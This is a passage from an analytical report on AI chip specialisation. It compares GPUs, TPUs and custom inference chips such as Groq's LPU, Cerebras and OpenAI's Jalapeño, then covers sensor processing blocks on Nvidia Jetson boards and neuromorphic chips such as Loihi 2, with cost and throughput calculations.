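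Fu's point about larger clusters is stronger. A cluster of 100,000 B200s has more than 120 times the peak capacity of DeepSeek's. This hardware was already on its way into use when he wrote, since OpenAI released a model trained on GB200s, which contain the same GPUs, two months after his essay. Dettmers could accept all of this, because it depends on buying more chips, and his complaint is that performance per dollar has stopped improving much.

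On that narrower claim, he overstates the slowdown. By the estimates above, the price of an H100-equivalent fell from $25,000 for the H100 to $14,600 for the B200, so computing power per dollar rose about 30% a year if two years separate them. Both figures count 8-bit operations, so none of that gain came from changing the number format. However, the B300 costs more per 8-bit operation than the B200, because Nvidia spent the extra money mostly on memory and 4-bit speed. Amazon's plans fit his argument better. When it announced Trainium4 in 2025, it promised six times its predecessor's speed with 4-bit numbers but only three times with 8-bit ones. Goldstuck reports that Amazon has since raised the 4-bit figure to ten times but plans for the chip to be only twice as energy-efficient.

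If GPUs keep improving by 30% a year for the same price, a chip with a threefold lead stays ahead for about four years. If Dettmers is right and the rate drops to 10%, the lead lasts more than eleven years. Google and Amazon would gain less from a slowdown than this suggests, because TPUs and Trainium have used the same one-off features, so their improvement would slow too. A slowdown would mainly help designs that avoid moving so much data, such as Taalas's hard-wired chip.

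### Which kind of hardware came first

If today's language models count as general-purpose AI, the first part of the forecasting question can be answered wherever one draws the line between specialised and commodity hardware.

| Meaning | Hardware behind today's models |
|---|---|
| Specialised: narrower than a CPU | Specialised in every disclosed case |
| Specialised: designed largely for neural networks | Partly for GPT-3's V100s, clearly for most later chips |
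| Specialised: narrower than a GPU | Yes for Gemini and Pangu, no for Grok, DeepSeek-V3 and the disclosed GPT models, both for Claude |
| Specialised: built for one model | Not in any disclosed case |
| Commodity: outsiders can buy or rent it | Commodity in every disclosed case, with limits in China |
| Commodity: outsiders can buy it | Yes for GPUs, recently and for few customers for TPUs, no for Trainium |
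| Commodity: an ordinary consumer product | Not in any disclosed case |

The third row is harder to settle because it depends on which model counts as the first general-purpose one. OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on GPUs, is a reasonable choice because it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. But Google had trained T5 on TPUs a year earlier. T5 could translate, summarise and answer questions, although its developers got the best results by training a separate copy for each task. If T5 counts, the first general-purpose model was trained on a chip more specialised than a GPU.

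If today's models do not count because they fall short of human-level AI, the question is still open. Human-level AI developed from current methods in the next few years will almost certainly run on chips more specialised than CPUs, because every leading developer already uses such chips. Whether they will also be more specialised than GPUs depends mostly on which developer builds it first. OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which have relied mainly on GPUs, had 55% of the five leading developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, while Google had 26% and Anthropic 19%. A rough forecast based on these shares is that GPUs are slightly more likely than not, with a substantial chance of TPUs or a mixture.

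The split between GPUs and specialised chips is even closer in contracts for new capacity. The J.P. Morgan report counts about 44 gigawatts in deals that leading AI developers have announced for 2026 or later. Nvidia has 28% of this and AMD 18%, so GPUs account for a little under half. Custom chips made with Broadcom account for another 23%, Amazon's Trainium for 16%, Google's TPUs for 14% and chips from Cerebras for 2%. Developers may not build everything they have announced, and many of these chips will run models for customers instead of training them.

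The custom chips could also change whether outsiders can get the hardware used to build a human-level system. OpenAI is designing its own chips with Broadcom, and outsiders may never be able to buy or rent them. The first is for inference, so it would not train such a system, but a successor might. If human-level AI takes a long time to arrive, more companies would have time to develop training chips for their own use.

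## 2024 to 2026: separate chips for separate parts of running a model

A company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another. In 2026 OpenAI tested its first chip for inference alone, Microsoft announced a new one, and Nvidia began selling racks of chips that handle part of text generation in place of its GPUs. Some of these chips should produce text more cheaply than a GPU. Some companies buy the fastest ones even though they cost more per token.

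"Specialised" here means narrower than a GPU or TPU that can both train and run large models. "Commodity" still means that anyone with the money can order the hardware, which is true of Nvidia's inference racks but not of the chip OpenAI is making for its own use. "Higher cost" can mean a higher price per chip or a higher cost per token.

### Why prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip

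A language model answers in two stages. In prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Both stages use the same weights, but the chip can do more work with each weight it fetches from memory during prefill, because it fetches the weight once and multiplies it by a number for every token in the prompt. In decode each token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip has to fetch every weight again for each new token and uses it only once per fetch. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes prefill as multiplying two matrices and decode as multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers.

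A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token for a single user, an Nvidia H100 has to read all of it from memory, which delivers 3.35 terabytes a second. Each read takes about 21 milliseconds, so the user can get at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so at that rate the chip does 6.7 trillion operations a second, about a third of 1% of its 8-bit peak.

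With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, reading the weights still takes 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 141, so the memory sits idle instead, for about 85% of the time. The two times are equal when about 295 tokens share each reading of the weights. Memory limits the speed below that number, and arithmetic limits it above.

### What batching does to the cost

Operators make decode cheaper by serving several users together, because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. Suppose an H100 costs $3 an hour. One user at 48 tokens a second receives 172,800 tokens an hour, at about $17.40 per million. If the chip had to read only the weights, ten users would each get the same speed for about $1.74 per million.

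But each user also needs a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, and users with different conversations can't share one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, with 10 left after loading the weights. If each cache takes 1 gigabyte, ten users fit. The chip then reads all 80 gigabytes at every step, so each user gets 42 tokens a second, at a cost of $1.99 per million tokens. Compared with serving one user, each person's speed drops by an eighth and the cost per token drops by almost 90%.

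The loss of speed grows with the amount of memory. If a chip with 288 gigabytes held the same model and filled the rest with caches, every step would read four times as much as it would for one user, so each person's answer would arrive at a quarter of the speed. A provider can therefore sell fast tokens or cheap tokens from the same chip, depending on how many people share it. Long conversations increase the slowdown, and Peake notes that the caches then become its main cause, rather than the weights.

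### Nvidia's chip for prefill

A GPU with very fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is wasteful for prefill. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and it is the most expensive component in the package of Nvidia's GB300. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for reading very long prompts. It uses the cheaper memory found in graphics cards (Nvidia, 2025).

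*Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) compares the CPX with Nvidia's ordinary Rubin GPU. The CPX has 60% of the Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic speed but only a tenth of its memory speed. By the calculation above, with half a byte per weight, the Rubin has to process about 410 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. The CPX has to process about 2,500, which long prompts easily supply.

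The CPX also lacks the fast links that connect Nvidia's GPUs, which Patel and colleagues price at around $8,000 per GPU. Their calculations for DeepSeek-V3 suggest that prefill would not need these links, because the chip could process at most 268,000 tokens a second, while its ordinary connection could carry the intermediate results for 18.3 million. They estimated that the CPX's memory would cost a fifth as much as the Rubin's, and that an ordinary Rubin doing the same prefill wastes $0.90 an hour on memory it hardly uses. These are analysts' estimates for a chip that was not yet on sale.

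In March 2026 Nvidia took the CPX off that year's schedule. Ian Buck, who runs its data-centre computing business, said in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that existing GPUs were sufficient for prefill, and that operators could shorten the wait for the first token by adding more of them. He still thought the chip was a good idea, but Nvidia could launch only a limited number of chips each year and had decided to concentrate on decode. The decision is therefore weak evidence about demand for a prefill chip, but it does show that Nvidia was willing to postpone a part that would probably have reduced the cost per token in favour of one that increases it.

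### Groq, Cerebras and memory on the chip

The part Nvidia chose came from Groq, a start-up whose language processing unit (LPU) holds weights in SRAM, the kind of memory that other processors use for caches. SRAM is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so each of Groq's LP30 chips has only 500 megabytes of it. Nvidia says a rack of 256 chips has a memory bandwidth of 40 petabytes a second. That is about 156 terabytes a second for each chip, 47 times the H100's figure. At that speed, processing four tokens each time the weights are read is enough to keep the LP30's arithmetic circuits busy.

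In exchange for this speed, each chip holds less data. The 70-gigabyte model would fill 140 LP30s, leaving no room for users' caches. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 2,000 chips, or nearly eight racks. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) conclude in *Nvidia* that LPUs alone are uneconomic for serving many people, although customers may pay a large premium for their speed.

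Groq's history also shows the risks of designing a chip. Its second-generation chip never reached customers because the links between chips could not run at the advertised speed. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its staff. Patel and colleagues put the price at $20 billion, while *How Groq-Nvidia Suit Tests Venture Capital Exit Math* (Dubin, 2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed $17 billion. Either sum is more than twenty times the $725 million estimated for designing a modern chip. Nvidia was paying for engineers and to save development time, and it had a product to show in less than four months.

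Nvidia uses the LPUs alongside its GPUs, and the two split the work within every layer of the model. The GPUs first handle attention, in which the model compares a user's new token with everything in that user's cache, because they have room for the caches. The LPUs then handle the feed-forward part, where the weights are the same for all users. The results travel back and forth for each layer, so the system divides the users into small groups, and one group's tokens can be on the LPUs while another's are on the GPUs.

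Buck said two racks of LPUs and one of Rubin GPUs could replace dozens of racks of LPUs and still produce 1,000 tokens a second for a user. He was discussing models with at least a trillion parameters, which would take up at least 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The two LPU racks have only 256 gigabytes of SRAM, so such a model would need more racks or would have to keep some weights in slower memory.

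The highest speed reported so far is for a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the system had produced 3,400 tokens a second on it, four times as many as the nearest competitor. Nvidia reported the result itself, but the benchmark is from an independent firm, Artificial Analysis. 3DTested, a hardware site, gives a target price of $45 per million tokens for trillion-parameter models, but this figure needs caution because Nvidia's August announcement contains no price. Buck said the racks add nothing for ordinary chatbots, recommendation systems or work that can run overnight.

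In that announcement Nvidia said the racks were in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to adopt them. In December Buck was still talking about shipping the first production racks, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, so few can have been in use before then. An early user, the security company CrowdStrike, uses them to run a model that makes security decisions, and had cut the model's running time to 50 milliseconds. Nvidia claims such models run up to 20 times as fast as on existing systems.

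Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire wafer, the silicon disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. Its third generation has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so the 70-gigabyte model fits on two wafers. As with Groq's design, this leaves little room for users' caches. OpenAI released a fast programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras hardware in February 2026, and claimed more than 1,000 tokens a second. Peake counts Cerebras among the few new designs with substantial real use. In December Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would combine their machines, using Nvidia's GPUs for prefill and Cerebras's system for the rest of inference.

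### OpenAI's case for one inference chip

Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom, handles every stage of inference. OpenAI's engineers argue against separate chips for prefill and decode because the balance between the two keeps changing. If a fleet of 100 chips were split evenly between the two stages and prefill grew from 50% of the work to 70%, the prefill chips would become the bottleneck and about 29 of the decode chips would be idle. The separate chips would have to be 1.4 times as fast at their own stages as chips that can do both for the two fleets to perform equally.

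Using separate chips also means sending each user's cache from one machine to another, which takes time and power. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) point out in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that Nvidia and AMD GPUs gain a good deal from splitting the stages even when all the chips are identical. They think pools of specialised chips can still do better where demand is large, steady and predictable.

Jalapeño has a grid of multipliers like a TPU's, but it can work efficiently on smaller matrices. Each group of cores has its own nearby section of HBM, which shortens the wait for data. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the chip's memory speed as 15.4 terabytes a second and its peak arithmetic rate as 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. To keep its multipliers busy, the chip must process about 220 tokens each time it reads the weights, roughly half as many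 as the Rubin needs, so the design favours decode but can still handle prefill.

With Jalapeño, OpenAI gives up the ability to train models on the chip and to use the software that already exists for Nvidia's chips. Its programmers, or more often its Codex programming tool, write separate code for each important operation, in some cases about 3,000 lines. Jalapeño is otherwise fairly flexible. Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip and watched it run the video game Doom.

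### The InferenceX results

InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how many tokens a system handles and how quickly each user gets them. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI uses it to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 on the first model in the table and with Nvidia's GB300 on the other two. The prompts are about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000. Each cell gives Jalapeño's result first. The last column is calculated from the chips' rated power.

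| Model | Tokens per second per kilowatt | Seconds for a whole answer | Top speed for one user, tokens per second | Jalapeño's peak work per chip, relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 | 1,459 and 535 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1, 670 billion | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 | 700 and 169 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 | 694 and 182 | 0.77 |

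Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as the Nvidia chips it would replace. But it is rated at only 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300, so each Jalapeño chip does less work than its Nvidia counterpart on the two larger models. A buyer with plenty of electricity would need more Jalapeño chips to do the same work on those models, and whether the buyer saved money would depend on the price of the chips.

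OpenAI's most dramatic figure is that Jalapeño delivers 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1. That comparison is at the GB300's top speed for one user, when it can serve almost no one else. It is fair for a customer who insists on such speed, but not for ordinary use.

These results are only partly independent. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of tests. SemiAnalysis has not seen results from AgentX, its harder benchmark, which uses long conversations with many turns and is closer to real use. All three models are older than those Nvidia and AMD now use for their own results.

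The result also depends on which Nvidia chip Jalapeño is compared with. Jalapeño uses the newest type of HBM, as does Nvidia's Rubin, while the GB200 and GB300 are a generation older. Against the best published Rubin results, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt but about the same number per dollar. Only Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Shan and colleagues expect it to make Jalapeño's tokens three to five times cheaper. In March, however, SemiAnalysis put the usual benefit at 1.5 to 2 extra tokens per step, which implies a smaller saving.

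Jalapeño was not yet in general use when OpenAI published these figures. The company expected a limited number of systems by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and SemiAnalysis expects most of the output in late 2027. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* says the chips are already deployed internally, but this probably refers to the test systems.

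### Microsoft, Etched and Taalas

Microsoft's Maia 300 is also for inference, especially for long prompts and for agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. *Beyond Nvidia* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start installing it on a large scale in 2027 and expects it to become the main inference hardware for its products.

The best evidence so far for Microsoft's chip programme is the Maia 200, which runs the company's Copilot assistant and some of OpenAI's models. Microsoft claims the chip offers 30% more performance per dollar than the best other hardware in its fleet. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), the original Maia never ran AI services at scale, and the Maia 200 was about six months late, partly because of changes OpenAI had asked for. Microsoft still buys chips from Nvidia and AMD.

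The start-up Etched went further in 2024 with Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers, not convolutional networks or newer designs such as Mamba. Etched claimed that a server with eight of these chips would produce more than 500,000 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model. That would take 70 quadrillion operations a second, 4.4 times the combined 8-bit peak of eight H100s. The claimed speed is the server's total output, which depends on having a great many users, and does not measure how long one user would wait for an answer.

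Shan and colleagues note that the large multiplier grids in Etched's chips can need large batches, or matrices of exactly the right size, to run efficiently. By August 2026 they had mentioned being able to test only Nvidia, AMD and Google chips against Jalapeño, so Etched's claim still lacks a comparable check. There is also no sign of a large deployment of Etched's chips.

Taalas's hard-wired chip avoids reading weights from memory. The company claims that its chip for Llama 3.1 8B generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. At four bits per parameter, that model is 4 gigabytes, so a conventional chip would have to read 68 terabytes a second to match that speed, 20 times an H100's memory bandwidth. But the model is less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K2.5, and Taalas's trial service for developers is far from a commercial deployment.

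### What buyers pay extra for

Speed is the clearest reason to adopt specialised chips. Companies use Groq's chips, and probably Cerebras's, even though each token costs more. A person can read only a few tokens a second, so 48 a second is plenty for a chatbot. But an agent may take a hundred steps to produce a result, and each step has to wait for the one before. If every step takes 1,000 tokens, the job takes 35 minutes at 48 tokens a second and under two minutes at 1,000 tokens a second. Buck expects fast tokens to sell for more as well, so the operator can still make a profit.

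The supply of electricity can matter more than its price. A full Jalapeño system draws about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At the Swiss price of €125 per megawatt-hour, that is less than €1,400 per chip a year, far below the price of a modern AI chip. But Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is limited more by power than by money, because connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than buying chips. When the power supply is fixed, a chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt lets the company sell 1.5 times as many tokens, so it can be worth buying even if it costs more for the same work.

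Some buyers are short of chips. Samsung makes the LP30, so it takes no capacity from TSMC, whose Taiwanese factories make nearly all other leading AI chips. The LP30 also uses no HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia can therefore sell LPUs without making fewer GPUs. This advantage comes from the supply chain and could disappear when the next version moves to TSMC.

Custom chips also reduce dependence on Nvidia, which Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists among OpenAI's motives, along with lower costs and more capacity. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Broadcom's margin on Jalapeño is smaller, though still high, so part of the saving comes from changing suppliers, as with Google's TPUs.

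Chip rents and token prices can move in opposite directions. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) cites Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, while some customers renewing contracts for older Nvidia chips were paying up to twice their original rent. If a chip's rent doubles and token prices fall by 60%, the chip has to produce five times as many tokens to cover the same share of its rent. The comparison is rough because the original rents date from before May. With better software and larger batches, a more expensive chip can still produce text at a lower cost than a less expensive one.

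So buyers are fairly willing to pay more per chip, but there is less evidence that they will pay more per token. Microsoft expects its own chips to save money, and Jalapeño's cost per token is about the same as Rubin's before speculative decoding. Only fast decode has attracted buyers at a clearly higher cost per token, and Nvidia considers fast decode a small part of the market.

### Using AI to design the chips

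OpenAI used its own models to help design Jalapeño and credits them with part of the project's speed. In the headline points of its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from design to production, but in the body text it says nine months from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The first deployment is planned for about two and a half years after that date, whereas Google's first TPU, a much simpler chip, took 15 months.

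OpenAI's engineers also used the models to make circuits smaller. In one case a model redesigned a multiplier so that it took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI later estimated that such changes had reduced circuit area by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% in the matrix unit. In August, SemiAnalysis had reported OpenAI's figure for the vector unit as 8%, and OpenAI has not explained the difference.

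Smaller circuits modestly reduce the price of each chip, and reduce the cost of designing it by less. If, for illustration, the two units filled half of the processor, the processor would shrink by 5% or 6%, while the memory and packaging would cost the same. OpenAI used the space saved to add more computing power.

In the worked case, halving the $100 million design cost halves the break-even volume from 10,000 chips to 5,000. The lower design cost would hardly affect OpenAI, because its next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, or about 80,000 chips, which is more than the 72,500 needed to break even on a $725 million design in the worked case. It would matter more to a company that needs several thousand chips and cannot justify its own design today.

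Shortening a chip project could lower its break-even volume more than cutting its design cost. Suppose GPUs offer 30% more performance each year for the same price, and the design in the worked case starts with a threefold lead. If the project takes 16 months, the lead falls to 2.1 and the break-even volume rises to about 87,000 chips. If it takes nine months, the lead is still about 2.5 and the break-even volume is about 21,500. Halving the design cost of the 16-month project would only reduce its break-even volume to about 44,000.

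It is still unclear whether AI can deliver such savings in general. OpenAI gives no design cost and no comparison with a similar team working without the models. Writing software and checking the design account for well over half of the $725 million estimate, so smaller arithmetic circuits do not reduce most of the cost. On the software side, Codex helped OpenAI get three open models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, and its code for selected operations was 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

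OpenAI's controlled tests used two small open-source processors of the kind found in embedded devices. Its models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. This may be partly because they could leave out features the test did not reward. OpenAI acknowledges that a production chip would need those features and much tighter limits on area.

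GPU makers can use the same tools. AMD found that OpenAI's model improved parts of its flagship GPU by up to 14% on measures of power, performance and area, and has included some of the changes in a design already sent for manufacture. If AI speeds up GPU design as much as the design of specialised chips, specialised chips will become cheaper to develop but will have less time to earn back the cost.

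## Chips for sensors, robots and other peripheral functions

An AI system that sees, hears or moves needs more hardware than the chip that runs its main model. Cameras and microphones come with many small, single-purpose circuits. So far these have taken work off the main processor without making it more specialised. However, robots and cars have much tighter limits on delay and power than data centres do.

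"Specialised" here means designed for a narrower range of tasks than a GPU, whether the hardware is a whole chip or one block on a larger chip. "Commodity" again means that anyone can buy the part. Most sensor hardware is both, because it is sold inside standard phones, cameras and computer boards.

### Why sensors suit fixed circuits

Most camera sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a red, green or blue filter. A processor then estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, corrects the distortions of the lens and reduces noise. It repeats these steps for every frame, whatever the picture shows. Designers can therefore build the steps into circuits with little risk that a new algorithm will make the chip useless, a serious danger with chips for neural networks.

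Delay and power also favour fixed circuits. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so it can't wait long for an answer from a distant server. A phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, enough to process video for three hours at 5 watts or thirty hours at half a watt.

Phone makers can also spread design costs over many more units. Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year, so a circuit that costs $100 million to design adds at most 50 cents to each phone if the cost is spread over one year's sales. For a company that makes 10,000 robots, the same design would add $10,000 to each. Robot makers therefore have good reason to buy chips that are also sold in larger markets, much as AI researchers once bought GPUs whose development had been funded by sales to gamers.

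### The data rate of a camera

Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer module for robots, accepts camera sensors with up to 24 million pixels (Nvidia, 2026). At 30 frames a second and 10 bits per pixel, a 24-million-pixel camera produces 24 million × 30 × 10 = 7.2 billion bits, or 900 megabytes, every second.

Suppose a processor next to the sensor finds up to 100 objects in each frame and describes each one in 20 bytes, enough for its type, position and size. It sends at most 60,000 bytes a second, 1/15,000 of the raw rate. By Horowitz's figures, reading eight bytes from a separate memory chip takes more than 1,000 picojoules, so the main processor would use at least 0.11 watts to read the raw stream from memory once. With ten cameras and five readings of each stream, that comes to at least 5.6 watts. This is a small amount for a server, but a Thor module has only 40 to 130 watts for everything.

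Sony's IMX500, announced in 2020, combines an image sensor with a small neural-network processor and can send out the results without the picture. If the picture is discarded, anything the network was not trained to report is lost. A robot asked to read the label on a bottle, for example, cannot do so from a list of objects. A general-purpose system often needs details that its designers did not foresee, so keeping the picture matters more for it than for a factory camera that only counts boxes.

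### Image processors, event cameras and phone chips

An image signal processor turns raw sensor data into a normal colour picture. It reduces the data much less but leaves most of the detail for later stages. The one in Thor can process up to 3.5 billion pixels a second, enough for nearly five of the 24-megapixel cameras.

Event cameras avoid producing most of the data in the first place. Each pixel works independently and stores the brightness level from its last event. It sends a new event only when the brightness has changed from that level by a set proportion. The event contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether the pixel became lighter or darker.

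How much data an event camera saves depends on how much of the scene is changing. An ordinary camera with 1,280 by 720 pixels, at one byte per pixel and 30 frames a second, produces 27.6 megabytes a second. If 1% of an event camera's pixels each send one four-byte event per frame time, it produces 1.1 megabytes a second, a 25th as much. If more than a quarter of the pixels do, it produces more data than the ordinary camera. This can happen on a walking robot, because nearly everything in view moves when the camera does.

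Speed is the more dependable advantage. An event camera can report a change in well under a millisecond, while an ordinary camera at 30 frames a second may take 33 milliseconds. But GPUs work best on regular grids of numbers, and events arrive irregularly, so developers often collect them into frames first, which loses some of the speed advantage.

Neural processing units in phones at first handled a few sensory tasks and later became more general. Apple's first, in 2017, did 600 billion operations a second and helped to recognise the owner's face. The version in the 2023 iPhone 15 Pro did 35 trillion. The following year, Apple reported that this phone could generate 30 tokens a second from a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Specialised circuits first added to phones for cameras have therefore made it easier to run small general-purpose models on them.

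### The fixed circuits on Nvidia's Jetson boards

Thor combines a GPU and a CPU with several more specialised blocks (Pathak, 2025, *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series*). The table gives peak rates for the T5000, the larger of the two modules.

| Block | Work | Can users program it? | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image signal processor | Turns raw sensor data into colour pictures | Settings only | 3.5 billion pixels a second |
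| Optical flow accelerator | Matches points between two pictures | Settings only | About 1.5 billion pixels a second |
| Video decoders | Decompress video | Settings only | 84 high-definition streams |
| Programmable vision accelerator | Filters pictures and tracks features | Yes, for a narrow range of work | 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second |
| GPU | Runs neural networks and other parallel programs | Yes | 517 trillion 8-bit operations a second |

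The vision accelerator has about 1% of the GPU's 8-bit capacity, so these blocks add little to the module's total computing power. They are useful because they can do routine work while the GPU runs neural networks.

Stereo vision shows how the blocks work together. A robot with two cameras side by side sees a nearby object in slightly different places in the two pictures. If the cameras are B metres apart, their focal length is f pixels and the object shifts by d pixels between the pictures, the object is f × B / d metres away. With cameras 10 centimetres apart and a focal length of 800 pixels, a shift of 40 pixels means the object is 2 metres away, and a shift of 8 pixels means it is 10 metres away.

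First, a circuit called the video image compositor straightens the pictures so that matching points lie on the same row. The optical flow accelerator then compares up to 128 positions to find each point's match, favouring matches that give neighbouring points similar distances. Finally, the vision accelerator marks the unreliable matches.

Nvidia ran this process on eight pairs of 960-by-600-pixel pictures at once. Thor handled about 29 frames a second from every pair without using its GPU, nearly ten times as many as its predecessor, Orin. The benchmark used synthetic pictures and had no GPU-only comparison, so it doesn't show how much time or energy the fixed circuits saved. Nvidia's object-tracking software gives a better idea of the gain. It could follow 12 video streams on Orin's GPU alone, and 16 when the vision accelerator took over part of the work.

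Stereo matching also does not always reduce the amount of data. Nvidia's circuit uses two bytes for each shift, so a full-resolution map of the shifts is as large as the two source pictures, which each use one byte per pixel. Computing one shift for every block of 4 by 4 pixels makes the map a sixteenth as large, but misses small objects.

### The neural accelerator that Nvidia dropped

Orin had two further specialised blocks, called deep learning accelerators (DLAs), which ran only neural networks. *Maximizing Deep Learning Performance on NVIDIA Jetson Orin with DLA* (Cherukuri and Knieps, 2023) explained how developers could use them. Nvidia reported that the DLAs did on average 3 to 5 times as much work per watt as Orin's GPU. The DLAs supplied 38% of the module's peak 8-bit capacity at full power and 74% in its 15-watt mode.

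Nvidia's comparison of its car chips lists a GPU and a DLA for Orin but only a GPU for Thor. The company said it dropped the DLA because transformers had become more important and it had made the GPU faster at running them.

Nvidia probably gave up some efficiency by doing this. Pathak says Thor is 3.5 times as energy-efficient as Orin, but his figure compares Thor's 4-bit operations with Orin's 8-bit ones. With 8-bit operations on both, Thor is about 1.75 times as efficient, which is a smaller advantage than the DLA had over Orin's GPU. But developers got a processor that could run new kinds of network as soon as they appeared.

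The pace of improvement also weakened the case for a separate block. Nvidia's roadmap shows its car computers improving from 24 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 1,000 trillion in 2024, or about 59% a year. At that rate, a threefold lead lasts 2.4 years. The comparison is rough because the 2016 computer contained several chips and the roadmap shows speed rather than work per watt.

The circuits that remain do older, more settled jobs. Semi-global matching, the method Nvidia uses for stereo vision, dates from 2005. Even some of these circuits may be dropped if neural networks learn to do the same work. Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that Tesla had removed the image signal processor, which prepares pictures, from AI5, its next car chip. AI5 is still specialised for neural networks.

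### Neuromorphic chips as a test

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout. Their artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses, or spikes, and compute mostly when a spike arrives. Each neuron's data is stored close to the circuits that use it. Designers hope these features will save energy when processing sensory data, which changes little from one moment to the next.

Intel's Loihi 2, the subject of many recent tests, can hold a million neurons per chip, according to *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026). Hala Point, the largest system built from it, can hold 1.15 billion, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain. Each chip has a 10-gigabit network link, according to the same paper, so the raw output of one 24-megapixel camera would use 72% of a chip's input capacity.

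The best results come from small tasks. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) used Loihi 2 to detect faults from the sound of a machine. The chip used a 474th of the dynamic energy of a server CPU and a 126th of that of a V100S, an older Nvidia GPU. Dynamic energy is the extra energy a chip uses while it computes. The paper projects that one Loihi 2 chip would draw 1.93 watts during this work, including 1.78 watts that it draws even when idle. Counting idle power would make its energy use about 13 times as high, but it would also raise the GPU's, so the overall advantage is uncertain. The measurements also leave out turning the recorded sound into input for the network.

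In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart, a standard beginner's exercise in machine learning. During training it drew a 600th of a CPU's power and made each update 2.8 times as fast, so the CPU used nearly 1,700 times as much energy per update. The task is so small, however, that a large processor uses most of its power just being switched on. The result is useful for a tiny controller that has to learn on battery power, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

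Energy and power should be compared separately, as a simulation of a worm's nervous system shows. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compared Loihi 2 with NEURON, a standard program for simulating nerve cells, running on a Jetson board. On the full model, Loihi 2 was 1,211 times as fast and used less than a 2,000th of the energy, but it still drew about half the power. Nearly all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. Part of the speed advantage may be due to the software, because NEURON is a flexible research tool that can simulate cells in great detail.

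Some advantages clearly come from the chip's design. In one kind of spiking network, signals between neurons arrive after different delays. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) found that adding these delays increased the energy use of a small Jetson board about sixfold, because its GPU had to keep the waiting signals in slower memory. The increase was marginal on Loihi 2, which has circuits for delays.

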